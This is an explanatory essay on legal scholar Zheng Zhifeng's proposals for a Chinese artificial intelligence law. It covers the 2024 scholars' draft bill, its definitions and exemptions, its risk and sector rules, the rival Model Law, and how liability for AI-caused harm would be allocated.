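# Zheng Zhifeng on the design and basic categories of a Chinese artificial intelligence law

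## The 2023 plan for an AI law and the question of what it should regulate

Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) is a Chinese legal scholar and professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Law of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, in Chongqing. Zheng writes on how a national AI statute should define its subject, how it should fit with other laws, and who should pay when AI causes harm. Zheng is also one of the seven drafters of Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), an unofficial 96-article bill (the "scholars' draft").

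The State Council, China's cabinet, put an artificial intelligence law (the "AI Law") on its agenda in June 2023. At the time, China had rules for several specific uses of AI but no law on AI as a whole. Anyone drafting one has to start with what Chinese lawyers call basic categories (*fanchou*): what the law regulates, whom it binds and how it defines both. These choices matter because a law on "AI" could be about software, data centres, companies that sell chatbots or hospitals that buy them.

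### Laws, regulations and ministry rules

"Law" has a narrow meaning in China. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* explains that only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can enact one, and that only the Constitution ranks higher. There are a little over 200 laws. The State Council's administrative regulations rank one level below them, and ministry rules and local regulations rank below those. According to China Justice Observer, ministries' rules must follow the laws and the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders, and must stay within the ministries' own powers. A law takes longer to make. By default a bill goes through three reviews, which NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature, estimates typically span six to fourteen months.

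By the end of 2023 China had three main sets of AI rules, all of them ministry rules. One covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user sees next in a feed or a shop. Another covered "deep synthesis", meaning techniques that generate or alter images, sound, video and text, including deepfakes. The third, on generative AI services such as chatbots, took effect on 15 August 2023 (King & Wood Mallesons, *人工智能的法律探究*, 2024). In *人工智能立法*, a comparison of Chinese and EU legislation, Xu and Zhang (2024) point out that all three rules apply only within China. They also find no overall system for grading AI risks, since each rule has its own rough scheme for the area it covers.

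The low rank of these rules also shaped their content, as two contributors argue in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a forum of short essays. Zhou Hui, who presents the rival Model Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences there, argues that low rank has limited both the reach of the existing rules and the tools available under them. Han Xuzhi, a law professor in Shanghai and another of the seven drafters of the scholars' draft, argues that the rules on algorithms and generative AI deal with *services* because the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has no wider remit. Surgical robots and driverless cars are products. On Han's account, they were left out because the regulator that moved first had no authority over them, not because anyone decided on principle to exclude them. A national law would not be confined to one regulator's remit.

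### What the State Council actually planned

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June (国务院, 2023). It intended to submit 17 bills to the Standing Committee of the legislature and named the ministry or agency drafting each one. It listed another 34 bills, including the AI Law, as ones it was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), and named no drafting body for them.

This was a fairly weak commitment, and the press made it sound stronger. Two days later, Global Times reported in *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) that a draft "will be submitted" that year. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, counted the AI bill among more than 50 measures up for review, a total that makes sense only if one adds the two groups together. In its English notice, the State Council (2023) reported the 17 draft laws and did not mention AI. Zheng quoted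 the "preparing" wording correctly in the 2024 forum but still took it as a sign that a unified, comprehensive AI law was about to emerge.

The State Council also planned to review an administrative regulation on network data security in 2023, with the Cyberspace Administration in charge of drafting it. The government was therefore further along with a regulation on data, one of the components of AI, than with a law on AI itself. This is close to the situation that Zheng's scheme describes.

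### Technology, elements, applications

Zheng's 21-page article "General Categories of AI Legislation" (人工智能立法的一般范畴) appeared in the journal *Digital Rule of Law* (数字法治) at the end of 2023. This account of its argument relies on the much shorter summary that Zheng gave in the 2024 forum, which cites the article. In the summary, Zheng describes AI as a concept with three layers: the technology itself, the elements it is made from, and its applications. Zheng concludes that a single AI law can hardly cover all of them.

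The elements are algorithms, computing power and data. Zheng takes them from a now-standard account of why AI took off after nearly 70 years of booms and slumps. Zheng quotes a 2020 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, on how they fit together. A machine-learning system uses computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. In a program that reads chest X-rays, for example, the data are the labelled scans, the algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, and computing power is the chips and electricity needed to repeat this a very large number of times.

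The three elements matter to lawyers because each raises its own legal problems, and data also has its own statutes. Zheng gives the example of the EU, where the AI Act sets requirements for the quality and lawfulness of training data, but a person whose data has been misused must still turn to the General Data Protection Regulation. Zheng expects a similar division in China, where the AI Law would collect what already works in the rules on the elements and other legislation would settle the rest.

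The application layer is more varied. AI is used in medicine, finance, transport and other fields, and the legal problems differ by use: liability for crashes with driverless cars, the handling of personal data with face recognition, and copyright with generative AI. It is less clear from the summary what the law should do about the technology layer. Zheng wrote sections on element legislation and application legislation, but none on the technology itself.

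### Five definitions

Article 94 of the scholars' draft, which Zheng signed with six others, turns ideas like these into five definitions. It defines AI as "technology that utilizes computers to simulate human intelligent behavior", whether for specialised or general purposes, and lists its uses as prediction, recommendation, decision-making and content generation, followed by "etc."

Han recommends almost the same wording in the forum. Computer scientists commonly describe their field as the science of simulating intelligent human behaviour by computer. As a legal definition this would also cover a great many ordinary automated systems, so Han adds the purpose and the use as further conditions. It is doubtful that these conditions exclude such systems. A simple program that applies fixed rules to decide who gets a parking permit also makes decisions, and it does work that a clerk used to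 do by thinking. The "etc." broadens the definition further. The EU definition, which Xu and Zhang quote, instead requires an AI system to operate with some degree of autonomy and to *infer* from its input how to produce an output. That test depends on how the system works, and it gives a court some ground for excluding the parking program. The Chinese wording is also difficult to apply to AI that does things people cannot do. Software that predicts the shape of a protein is plainly meant to count, since prediction is on the list, but it is hard to say which human behaviour it simulates.

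Three more definitions set out the roles. Developers are the individuals and organisations that develop AI products and services, providers are those that provide them, and users are those that use them. These definitions are nearly circular, and they are broad. A student who puts a homework bot online is a provider. A company that builds a model, sells access to it and runs its own help desk on it is a developer, a provider and a user. Zheng builds on the same three roles in the 2024 article on liability, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*.

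"User" is an odd category because the scholars' draft applies it both to people the law protects and to people it holds liable. In Chapter III, users have a right to know what a product does and a right to stop using it. Under Article 86, a user who is at fault has to compensate the victim. A hospital that runs a diagnostic system and a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash are both users on this definition, although one would expect the law to require quite different things of them.

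The three roles of developer, provider and user do not cover everyone involved with AI. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has none of these roles, and a firm that only rents out servers also seems to fall outside them. Article 35 gives some protection to people whose rights AI may significantly affect, including a right to demand an explanation, but the draft has no defined term for them. The EU's list of roles is longer and, according to Xu and Zhang, includes importers, distributors and affected persons.

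The fifth definition covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. It sets no threshold of size or skill, so the better chatbots of 2023 would arguably have met it. Article 77 gives developers of such AI special duties, including regular safety assessments whose results go to the regulator. A developer could not tell from the definition alone whether these duties apply. Article 90 covers liability for foundation models, the large models on which others build their products, but Article 94 does not define them.

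### Han Xuzhi: the law governs conduct

Han's essay in the forum starts from the principle that law can regulate what people do but not a technology, so the AI Law should not regulate AI as such. Han would have the law cover only the making, offering and using of AI products and services.

Han wants the law to cover the whole chain of AI activities. The EU ties its rules to the moment when someone places a system on the market or puts it into service. Han objects that this condition is borrowed from product liability and does not belong in the regulation of innovation. Han would also cover activities abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations. Articles 1 and 2 of the scholars' draft follow this position closely. Article 94 defines AI as a technology, and the scope clause applies to the "development, provision, and use" of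 that technology, so the two are consistent.

Han also rejects dividing the subject by elements. Some writers already add networks and use scenarios as a fourth and fifth element, so the list is unstable. Han's more serious objection is that a law divided into rules on elements would obscure its own purpose and have no clear boundary with internet law. For the last point, Han cites Chen Liang, whose article appeared in the same issue of *Digital Rule of Law* as Zheng's.

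From the same principle come four exclusions, and Han gives a reason for each.

- **Pure research.** Han distinguishes development (开发) from research and development (研发). If the law covered research, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, and science would suffer. The dividing line is whether a product or service eventually reaches third parties or the public.
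- **Free open-source AI.** Whoever gives a model away can hardly control what others do with it, and the industry depends on such gifts. Extra duties would discourage them.
- **Personal or family use.** Smart devices are in millions of homes, and some people train models to their own taste. Han thinks the law should deal with relationships in which one side has far more digital power than the other, and would leave households to the Civil Code. China's Personal Information Protection Law has a similar exception.
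- **Military use.** Armed forces could not fully comply with the duties in a civilian statute or report directly to a civilian regulator, so they need separate rules.

Article 95 of the scholars' draft has the same four exemptions. Three are outright exclusions, and the fourth leaves military development and use to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The wording is looser than Han's, which matters most for open source. Han would exempt the act of *providing* a free open-source model, but the drafters exempted "free and open-source AI" itself, a strange slip in a text built on the idea that law governs conduct. Read literally, this could exempt a company that screens job applicants with a model it downloaded for free. The drafters surely did not intend this. Under Article 90, those who build on a foundation model are liable for what they do with it, but the provider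 of an open-source model does not share that liability. This exception would be unnecessary if open-source AI were outside the law altogether.

The other exclusions raise the same problem. Article 95 excludes research from the law, yet Article 29 provides for state funding of basic AI research. Personal use is also excluded, yet users of autonomous vehicles must master the driving functions, even though people often drive for personal purposes. Article 95 is probably best read as lifting certain duties while leaving the state's promises of support in place, but the rule on drivers would still conflict with the exclusion for personal use.

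### Do the two disagree?

Han and Zheng seem at first to disagree about what the AI Law should regulate, but they are mostly answering different questions. Han writes that neither AI technology nor its elements are objects of the AI Law, and uses the same Chinese terms for them that Zheng uses for the first two layers (智能科技 and 智能要素). Zheng writes that the AI Law cannot do without legislation on the elements. Han does not name Zheng as an opponent, however. Zheng asks how many laws it takes to deal with something as many-sided as AI, while Han asks what one of those laws should cover. Someone could accept that AI has three layers and still limit the AI Law to the third, leaving the elements to the statutes on data and networks.

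Their views also overlap in practice. Article 24 of the scholars' draft allows developers to train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment, on certain conditions. Zheng could call this a rule about data, while Han could call it a rule about what developers do.

The difference between Zheng's layers and Han's test has practical consequences for computing power. Zheng would have the AI Law take over what works in existing rules on the elements and restate it from the standpoint of AI. He notes with approval that the drafters of both scholarly bills arranged their chapters on promoting AI largely by algorithms, computing power and data. In the scholars' draft, much of that chapter is encouragement and places no duty on anyone outside government. Articles 15 and 16, however, require operators of computing infrastructure to carry out regular inspections and strengthen their security,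 and allow the authorities to transfer a facility to another operator if the current one can no longer run it. Running a data centre is not obviously developing, providing or using an AI product, so by Han's test these duties belong in another statute, although Han signed the draft that contains them. Zheng's layers describe this part of the draft better, but the scope clause in Article 2 does not quite cover it.

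## The scholars' draft of 2024 and Zheng's case for a law with deliberate gaps

Zhang and colleagues presented the scholars' draft in Beijing on 16 March 2024, three days after the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, was one of its leading authors. Five of the other six teach at universities: Zheng, Han, Yang Jianjun in Xi'an, Zhao Jingwu at Beihang University in Beijing and Xu Xiaoben in Wuhan. The sixth, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Unofficial drafts can influence legislation. Global Times reported at the launch that scholars usually supply two or three drafts before China passes an important law. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, cite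 the Personal Information Protection Law as a statute that experts helped to shape.

The draft has nine chapters. The first two cover general principles (Articles 1–13) and measures to promote AI (Articles 14–31). Chapter III gives users rights, and Chapter IV sets out the duties of developers and providers, with a separate section on "critical AI". Chapter V covers supervision, and Chapter VI covers nine special uses. The last three chapters cover international cooperation, legal liability, and definitions and exclusions.

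Two months later, in Yang and colleagues' forum in the Beihang University journal, Zheng published a short essay on what an AI Law can and cannot do. Its title names three tasks: stating (表白), leaving blank (留白) and filling in (补白). 留白 is also the term for the empty space a painter leaves on purpose. The essay is about the future law in general. It uses examples from both scholarly bills and is not meant to defend the one Zheng had signed.

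### What to state and what to leave blank

Zheng thinks the AI Law should begin by putting into statute what China has already learned about governing AI, so that companies know the rules and can see where the red lines are. Zheng would have it do this in three ways:

- turn the existing consensus on AI ethics into general legal principles;
- collect the useful lessons of local legislation and give them a higher legal rank;
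- answer the main problems of the industry, such as legal liability and compliance duties.

The local laws may be less useful than Zheng suggests. Wang and colleagues find that the AI regulations of Shanghai and other places typically repeat existing provisions and promote the local industry, without adding new legal norms. Local rules on driverless cars are a better example, because cities had to create new rules there.

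Zheng then warns against confusing an AI Law (人工智能法) with AI legislation (人工智能立法), which covers every statute and regulation on the subject. Zheng gives three reasons why one law cannot solve all of the industry's problems. First, no codification in history has captured every rule its society needed. Even China's Civil Code, which covers a much older field, leaves a great deal open, and AI changes faster. Second, the AI Law would span public and private law, and lawyers do not yet agree on its basic categories. Third, AI has three layers, as Zheng had argued in 2023.

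Zheng predicts that the future law will very probably be "coarse rather than fine" (宜粗不宜细), an old maxim of Chinese lawmaking. He gives three reasons: the unsettled categories, the needs of industry and the need to coordinate legislative resources. He therefore expects many questions to stay open. Cheng Ying uses the same maxim in the forum to recommend that the articles be coarse, so that they can guide later laws for particular industries.

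Zheng would leave gaps in the AI Law where people do not yet agree. For example, the law would omit property rights in data and leave an opening for later legislation. This approach fits awkwardly with Zheng's list of matters the law should state. That list includes liability for AI because industry needs an answer, yet there is hardly more agreement about liability than about data. Zheng does not explain how to choose when a question is both urgent and disputed.

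### Who fills the gaps

Laws on the three elements would fill some of the gaps, and application statutes, each covering one use of AI, would fill the rest. Zheng's examples of application statutes are the separate laws on automated vehicles in Germany, Britain and South Korea.

Zheng proposes a general part and a special part to connect the AI Law with these laws. A chapter on special uses would state the typical problem of each use and guide later application statutes. Xu and Zhang also recommend a general-plus-specific structure in their comparison with EU law. Zheng would add clauses that defer to another law where it "provides otherwise" (法律另有规定). These clauses would cover the rights, duties and liability of the three roles, and the approval and supervision of products.

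A clause of this kind sets a rule that applies until a more specific law replaces it, so it does not leave a true gap. A court would have a rule to apply in a crash case, but it would find nothing in the AI Law to help it decide who owns a dataset.

### An example: driverless taxis in Shenzhen

Suppose that the scholars' draft is in force and a company wants to run driverless taxis in Shenzhen. The cars film passengers and passers-by, so the company has to comply with data law. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies issued provisions on automotive data. Wang and colleagues summarise these as requiring informed consent, transparency and collecting no more data than necessary. A separate notice covers the high-precision maps that such cars use. In Zheng's terms, all these rules are legislation on the elements. The draft adds little to them, although its Article 34 also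 forbids collecting non-essential personal information.

Article 75 requires "appropriate" licences for road testing, demonstration, market launch and transport operation, but does not specify who grants them or on what conditions. The company must make sure its cars are safe. When a car is in danger, it must not discriminate unreasonably between other people on the road, which presumably governs whom the car may hit if it cannot avoid everyone.

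The company has to look elsewhere for the details. In November 2023, four ministries announced a pilot programme for the approval and road use of autonomous vehicles. The Ministry of Transport followed in December with a safety guideline that allows staff to supervise fully autonomous vehicles remotely in designated zones. Shenzhen has had its own regulation since August 2022, which was China's first comprehensive regulation on autonomous vehicles. Zheng cites all three as examples of how more specific rules can fill the gaps in an AI law.

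If one of the taxis hits a cyclist, the general rule in Article 86 determines who pays, unless other laws provide otherwise. A later national statute on driverless cars could therefore set its own liability rule without an amendment to the AI Law.

The clause works less well for existing rules. "Law" here presumably has its narrow meaning, which leaves out Shenzhen's regulation. As a special economic zone, Shenzhen can adapt national law within its own borders, so its rules might survive there. An ordinary city could not do this. Article 49 has a similar limit, since it refers only to licensing requirements in laws and administrative regulations. The general wording of Article 75 would have to cover the rest.

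China also began working out the details for driverless cars before it had an AI Law to set the general rules. By August 2024 the authorities had issued more than 16,000 test permits and designated over 32,000 kilometres of public road for testing. Zhang Linghan has since described Chinese regulation as a whole in similar terms, writing in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that it stands out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems, not for a single overarching law.

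### Critical AI and the nine special uses

The draft combines regulation by risk with regulation by sector. The risk side rests on the category of critical AI, which Article 50 defines as:

- AI in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
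- other cases that laws and administrative regulations prescribe.

The authorities decide which systems qualify and publish the results. A provider has seven working days to register after being notified. Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security management unit, name a responsible person, assess the risks at least once a year and report the results. They must also tell users about the risks they find, prepare an emergency plan and report any merger or dissolution. Article 62 allows the authorities to carry out random inspections and commission outside audits.

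Article 61 adds a broader system of grades, in which the authorities sort AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do. They adjust the standards as technology and uses change. The article does not set the number of grades or attach duties to them, except that critical AI gets special supervision. Importance is an odd measure of risk, since a system can matter a great deal to the economy without being dangerous.

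At the launch, Cheng Ying told Global Times that the EU has four levels of risk, while the Chinese draft focuses only on critical AI. This understates the draft's obligations, because Articles 41–48 apply to ordinary AI as well. Every developer and provider must assess security risks before offering a product, keep the assessment report for at least three years, and report major security incidents. A small company with a harmless chatbot would have to do this too, unless one of the draft's exclusions applied.

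The sector side is in Chapter VI, which has one article for each of nine uses.

| Article | Use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | Government decisions | AI output is only a reference for administrative acts |
| 70 | Courts | AI output is only a reference; users can withdraw at any time |
| 71 | News | Those who use AI must review items before release and label AI content more visibly |
| 72 | Medicine | Users need the proper licences; AI output is only a reference |
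| 73 | Social bots | Providers control the bots' output; users must not manipulate opinion on goods or businesses |
| 74 | Biometric recognition | There must be a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, with a preference for other methods |
| 75 | Autonomous driving | Companies need licences and must ensure safety; users must master the functions |
| 76 | Social credit | Scoring must not infringe equal access to public services |
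| 77 | General-purpose AI | Developers must use value alignment (making a system's aims fit human values) and report safety assessments |

Zheng counts general-purpose AI among the nine, although it is a kind of technology and not a sector. Finance and education are missing, though Zheng mentions both as fields that AI is changing. The rules are also coarse in the way Zheng predicts. Treating a software diagnosis as a "reference" for a doctor makes sense, but it is hard to see how this rule would apply to a surgical robot that cuts by itself.

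The two systems overlap. A driverless taxi can kill someone, so it would almost certainly count as critical AI, and its provider would have the duties in Articles 51–57 as well as those in Article 75. A news site that uses AI to write match reports is unlikely to count as critical AI, but Article 71 would still apply to it. It makes sense to have both systems, since a risk category alone would miss problems specific to one use. The draft does not settle what happens when the two conflict, or which authority would then decide.

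Size is the most doubtful test for critical AI. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Liu and Ma (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, call this threshold rigid, partly because distillation, a way of compressing models, can preserve much of a model's performance with less computing power. They would write different rules for different uses. Article 50 gives no figure and also makes scale of use a factor, so regulators could adapt more easily, but a developer cannot tell from the text where the threshold is.

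### The Model Law's negative list

The rival Model Law controls risk mainly through permits. Zhou Hui led the project, which released version 1.0 in August 2023 and a small revision, 1.1, that September. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024. The latest version, 3.0, came out on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025).

It centres on a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. Under version 1.0, as translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a company needs a permit before it develops or provides anything on the list. The applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It submits its management systems, technical documents and a security assessment. The regulator has 10 working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for the full review, which it can extend by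 10. If a technical improvement or a new use changes the risks, the company has to apply again.

Version 1.0 required filing, a lighter form of registration, for products and services outside the negative list. Zhou explains in the forum that version 2.0 limited this requirement to providers with a certain number of users and exempted developers who offer nothing to the public. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list, as did *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, in which Zhou, Cao and colleagues also describe a safe harbour that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, help for small firms and a procedure for checking whether laws still suit the technology. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) covers an updated proposal, evidently version 3.0, that includes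 recommendations on AI in medicine and finance, so the Model Law has moved some way towards regulation by sector.

The bills differ mainly in when the state intervenes. Under the Model Law, the maker of a listed medical system must get permission before starting development. Under the scholars' draft, the company assesses the system itself and can put it on the market unless another law requires a licence. The extra duties begin when the authorities identify the system as critical. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Model Law, call the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the scholars' draft more flexible and favourable to innovation. That seems fair, although the draft's flexibility means patients may use a dangerous system before anyone has classified it.

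Zhou defends the list as more predictable, arguing that vague grading standards would upset companies' plans and raise their costs, whereas companies can check a list in advance to see whether they need a permit. This is a reasonable criticism of Article 61, but version 1.0 does not contain the list. It leaves the regulator to write and update one based on importance to the economy and society and on potential harm, criteria very close to those in Article 61. Until the regulator does so, companies will know little more about whether they need a permit under version 1.0 than under Article 61.

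### The objection to regulating by risk

Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, questions the approach both bills share. Lin argues that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that risk management allows harm to happen. Lin wants the AI Law to respect the autonomy of science while responding to the different values at stake in each use. Its tools would be new rights for individuals, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and powers for regulators to experiment.

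The point about classification applies fully to the draft. Someone may ask the same chatbot for a recipe and for advice about chest pain. Whether the chatbot has a "significant impact" on life depends on how people use it, which the developer may not know beforehand. Regular updates under Article 61 allow the authorities to correct mistakes, but they do not make the initial classification easier.

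The claim that risk management lets harm happen is only partly true of this draft, because AI not classified as critical is still subject to the general duties in Chapter IV and the liability rules. Under Article 35, people whom AI may significantly affect can also reject a decision made by AI alone. The draft provides for regulatory pilots as well. Much of what Lin recommends is therefore already in the draft, alongside the risk categories.

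However, the draft has no list of forbidden uses, while the EU bans some. In his own contribution to the forum, Yang Jianjun, thinking particularly of law enforcement, wants to prohibit certain evaluations of people from their faces or fingerprints, and to prevent AI systems for social scoring and for detecting emotions at work or in education. The draft, which Yang also signed, regulates biometric recognition and social credit scoring in Articles 74 and 76 but does not ban them.

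Scholars were still arguing about risk in 2026. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that a law built only around a list of risks could stop matching what the technology can do. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, still favours a single AI law, with trust as its purpose, that combines risk grades with rules adapted to each use. This structure is close to that of the scholars' draft.

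### Development and safety

The draft has almost as many articles on safety as on development, with 17 on the duties of developers and providers in Chapter IV and 18 on promotion in Chapter II. Chapter II mostly encourages development, for example through shared computing power for small firms, open-source projects, insurance for AI products, tax credits and training. The duties in Chapter IV, however, are binding, and in serious cases the authorities can fine violators up to 50 million yuan or five percent of the previous year's turnover.

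Two other articles soften the duties. Article 66 provides for regulatory pilots, in which the authorities can ease entry conditions, risk assessment, audits and legal liability. Article 93 allows them to reduce or waive administrative penalties for an organisation that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates with the investigation and corrects its mistakes. Developers and providers that also admit guilt can have criminal penalties reduced or waived. Article 93 gives companies a sensible incentive to invest in compliance. Article 66 is riskier, because it allows weaker risk assessment for untested systems, where assessment matters most, and sets no minimum level of protection for outsiders, such as pedestrians near a test car.

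Writing under their own names, the drafters emphasised different sides of this balance. Zhang Linghan argues in the forum that China is a "leading catcher-up" in AI and, borrowing a phrase from Premier Li Qiang, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang therefore wants lighter duties and some room for error, and presents critical AI as a way to keep duties light for everyone else. Yang calls safety the precondition for long-term development and would make it both a purpose and a basic principle of the law, and build it into the rules on each special use. Yang also warns, however, that excessive control could stifle the technology. Zhao Jingwu, writing with Zhou Ruijue, favours development most and calls innovation the primary aim of AI legislation.

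Zheng's essay does not discuss how much safety to give up for faster development, or the reverse. Zheng wants the AI Law to draw red lines and to show a "development orientation" by addressing industry's problems, and mentions industry's needs as one reason the law will probably be coarse. Zheng supported the draft as a whole by signing it, but the arguments for it are Zhang's and Yang's.

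## Zheng's 2024 proposals on who pays when AI causes harm

Zheng wanted the AI Law to settle liability, among other matters, and in 2024 he published two articles on it as sole author. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, in the Wuhan University journal *Law Review* (法学评论), is about what he calls application liability. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, in *Science of Law* (法律科学), is about defective AI products.

Chinese tort law has three standards of liability. Under fault liability, the victim must prove that the defendant was at fault. Under presumed fault, the defendant pays unless it can disprove fault. Under no-fault liability, the defendant pays even if it was not at fault. The Civil Code makes fault liability the default and allows the other two only where a statute provides for them. The drafters of the AI Law, rather than judges, must therefore decide whether AI companies should pay regardless of fault.

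### One regime for products and services

Application liability (应用责任) covers harm from the deployment and use of an AI product or service. China already holds makers of defective products liable without fault, but much AI is provided as a service. The same diagnostic program might run inside a hospital scanner or on a website, and a misdiagnosed patient would first have to argue over whether it counted as a product. Zheng prefers application liability because it covers both products and services.

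Zheng uses three principles to choose the defendant: relief for the victim, a "one-stop" claim (一站式) and risk. He concludes that the developer should not be the first party liable. A delivery robot illustrates why. A pedestrian can read the delivery company's name on its side but probably doesn't know who trained its vision model. The developer also has little control over where the robot goes or whether anyone cleans its cameras.

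This is less convincing for a chatbot that its developer runs on its own servers and can change quickly. The developer is usually also the provider in that case, so it would be liable as the provider. Zheng also wants the law to define the liability of providers and users separately for products and for services, since control is divided differently in each.

### Liability that rises with risk

Zheng proposes fault liability for low-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and no-fault liability for high-risk AI. He rejects a single standard for all AI as too inflexible. In his view, these graded standards fit the general principles of tort law and extend the graded regulation of AI to liability.

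Zheng gives three reasons for the no-fault rule: it compensates victims fully, shares the risks of the technology fairly and avoids conflicts within the liability system. For the last reason, he probably has product liability in mind. The maker of a defective surgical robot is already liable without fault, and it would be odd if a company offering an equally dangerous service could escape liability by showing that it had been careful.

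### The scholars' draft: Articles 85 to 91

Zhang and colleagues, including Zheng, also place liability first on the provider. Under Article 85, a provider pays if its AI causes harm and it has not met its obligations under the AI Law. For critical AI, it also pays if it cannot prove that it was not at fault. If another law caps compensation, the cap applies unless the developer or provider acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

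Article 86 makes users liable for their own fault. A developer or provider that has breached its duties bears "corresponding" liability, but the article does not explain how to divide the loss.

The remaining articles deal with more specific problems:

- **Misuse of a service (Article 87).** If someone uses an AI service to make defamatory pictures, the victim can notify the provider, giving initial evidence and their real identity. The provider must forward the notice promptly. If it does not take the necessary measures in time, it shares liability for the additional harm. A provider that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the user.
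- **Defective products (Article 88).** Victims can sue the producer and seller. Providers and users who have paid a victim can recover the money from them.
- **Punitive damages (Article 89).** These require a known, significant safety risk, a failure to act and serious circumstances.
- **Foundation models (Article 90).** The provider of the underlying model is jointly liable if it knew or should have known of illegal use and did nothing, unless the model is open-source.
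- **Insurance (Article 91).** Victims can claim directly from the insurer of the provider or user. Article 26 encourages developers and providers to buy insurance but does not oblige them to.

The strictest standard in the draft is therefore presumed fault, which Zheng's article reserves for the middle level of risk. The categories of "critical" and "high-risk" AI need not match exactly, but there is still a real disagreement, because Zheng would make even a careful provider pay when the most dangerous class of AI hurts someone, and the draft would not. This is unsurprising, since seven people signed the draft and Zheng wrote the article alone. The clause in Article 86 that defers to other laws would let an application statute go further, but Article 85 has no such general clause for providers.

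Zheng went further on users in *人工智能使用者的立法定位及其三维规制* (2025), proposing that they have duties of reasonable use, risk management, supervision and providing information. Their civil liability would depend on whether the claim concerns a product or its application, the level of risk, and whether the AI assists a person or replaces one. Article 86 applies the same fault rule to a law firm that drafts letters with a chatbot and a hospital that uses a surgical robot, but Zheng's distinctions would allow a court to treat them differently.

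### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery company buys a robot and uses it to carry parcels. The robot knocks over a pedestrian, who has done nothing wrong and loses 200,000 yuan in medical costs and wages. Nobody can show what went wrong.

Chen, Yuan and Li (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe how a robot maker, a model company, a cloud platform and suppliers of chips and sensors may all contribute to one robot. The model company may know nothing about the robot's movements, and the maker may be unable to explain a model update. If the companies' records of software versions, permissions and activity do not match up, a contract dividing responsibility between them will not be enough to reconstruct an accident.

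This example assumes that the delivery company counts as the provider and has no insurance. The table separates the two situations because a company may be unable to explain an accident but still able to prove that it tested, maintained and supervised the robot properly.

| Rule | The company cannot prove it took care | The company can prove it took care |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Pedestrian bears 200,000 yuan | Pedestrian bears 200,000 yuan |
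| Presumed fault | Company pays 200,000 yuan | Pedestrian bears 200,000 yuan |
| No-fault | Company pays 200,000 yuan | Company pays 200,000 yuan |
| Scholars' draft, critical AI | Company pays 200,000 yuan | Pedestrian bears 200,000 yuan |
| Scholars' draft, other AI | Pedestrian bears 200,000 yuan | Pedestrian bears 200,000 yuan |

Zheng's no-fault rule and the draft's rule for critical AI produce different results only when the company can prove that it took care. A well-run company may often be able to prove this, because keeping good records is much easier than explaining why a neural network did something.

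The last row covers a pedestrian who cannot prove a breach of the AI Law. Article 85, read literally, does not require the breach to have caused the accident, so a company that had lost its safety assessment report might have to pay for an unrelated collision. A court would probably require some connection between the breach and the accident.

A slow pavement robot may also not be critical AI, and the delivery company may not be its provider. The company bought and operates the robot, so a court could call it a user. The pedestrian would then have to prove the company's fault under Article 86, even if the robot were critical AI, because the presumption in Article 85 applies only to providers. The pedestrian could still sue the robot's maker as a provider, but would lose the single obvious defendant that Zheng's one-stop principle is meant to ensure.

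Insurance could change the result. If the company were insured for 120,000 yuan, Article 91 would let the pedestrian claim that sum from the insurer and the remaining 80,000 from the tortfeasor. The article does not say that the insurer pays only when its client is liable. If the drafters intended that limit, the pedestrian would get nothing from the careful company's insurer.

Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep fault as the general rule and help victims through transparency duties and rules on disclosing evidence. These measures would work well if the company had a log showing a faulty camera and refused to hand it over, but they would not help in the present case, where there is no explanation to disclose.

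Chinese judges are already considering such cases without an AI Law. In June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined rules of "layered liability" for harm caused by AI-powered robots (Li 2026, *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*).

### When the product is defective

The pedestrian could also sue the maker for selling a defective robot. Product liability is no-fault, so the maker can be liable even if it took care, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. If nobody can show what went wrong, that claim may fail too. No-fault application liability would avoid this problem if the pedestrian only had to show that the robot caused the injury.

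Zheng wants the state to start drafting the AI Law while it revises the Product Quality Law, so that the rules on product safety and product liability are consistent. Otherwise, one law might require a company to keep updating its software, while under the other the product was judged only by its condition on the day of sale.

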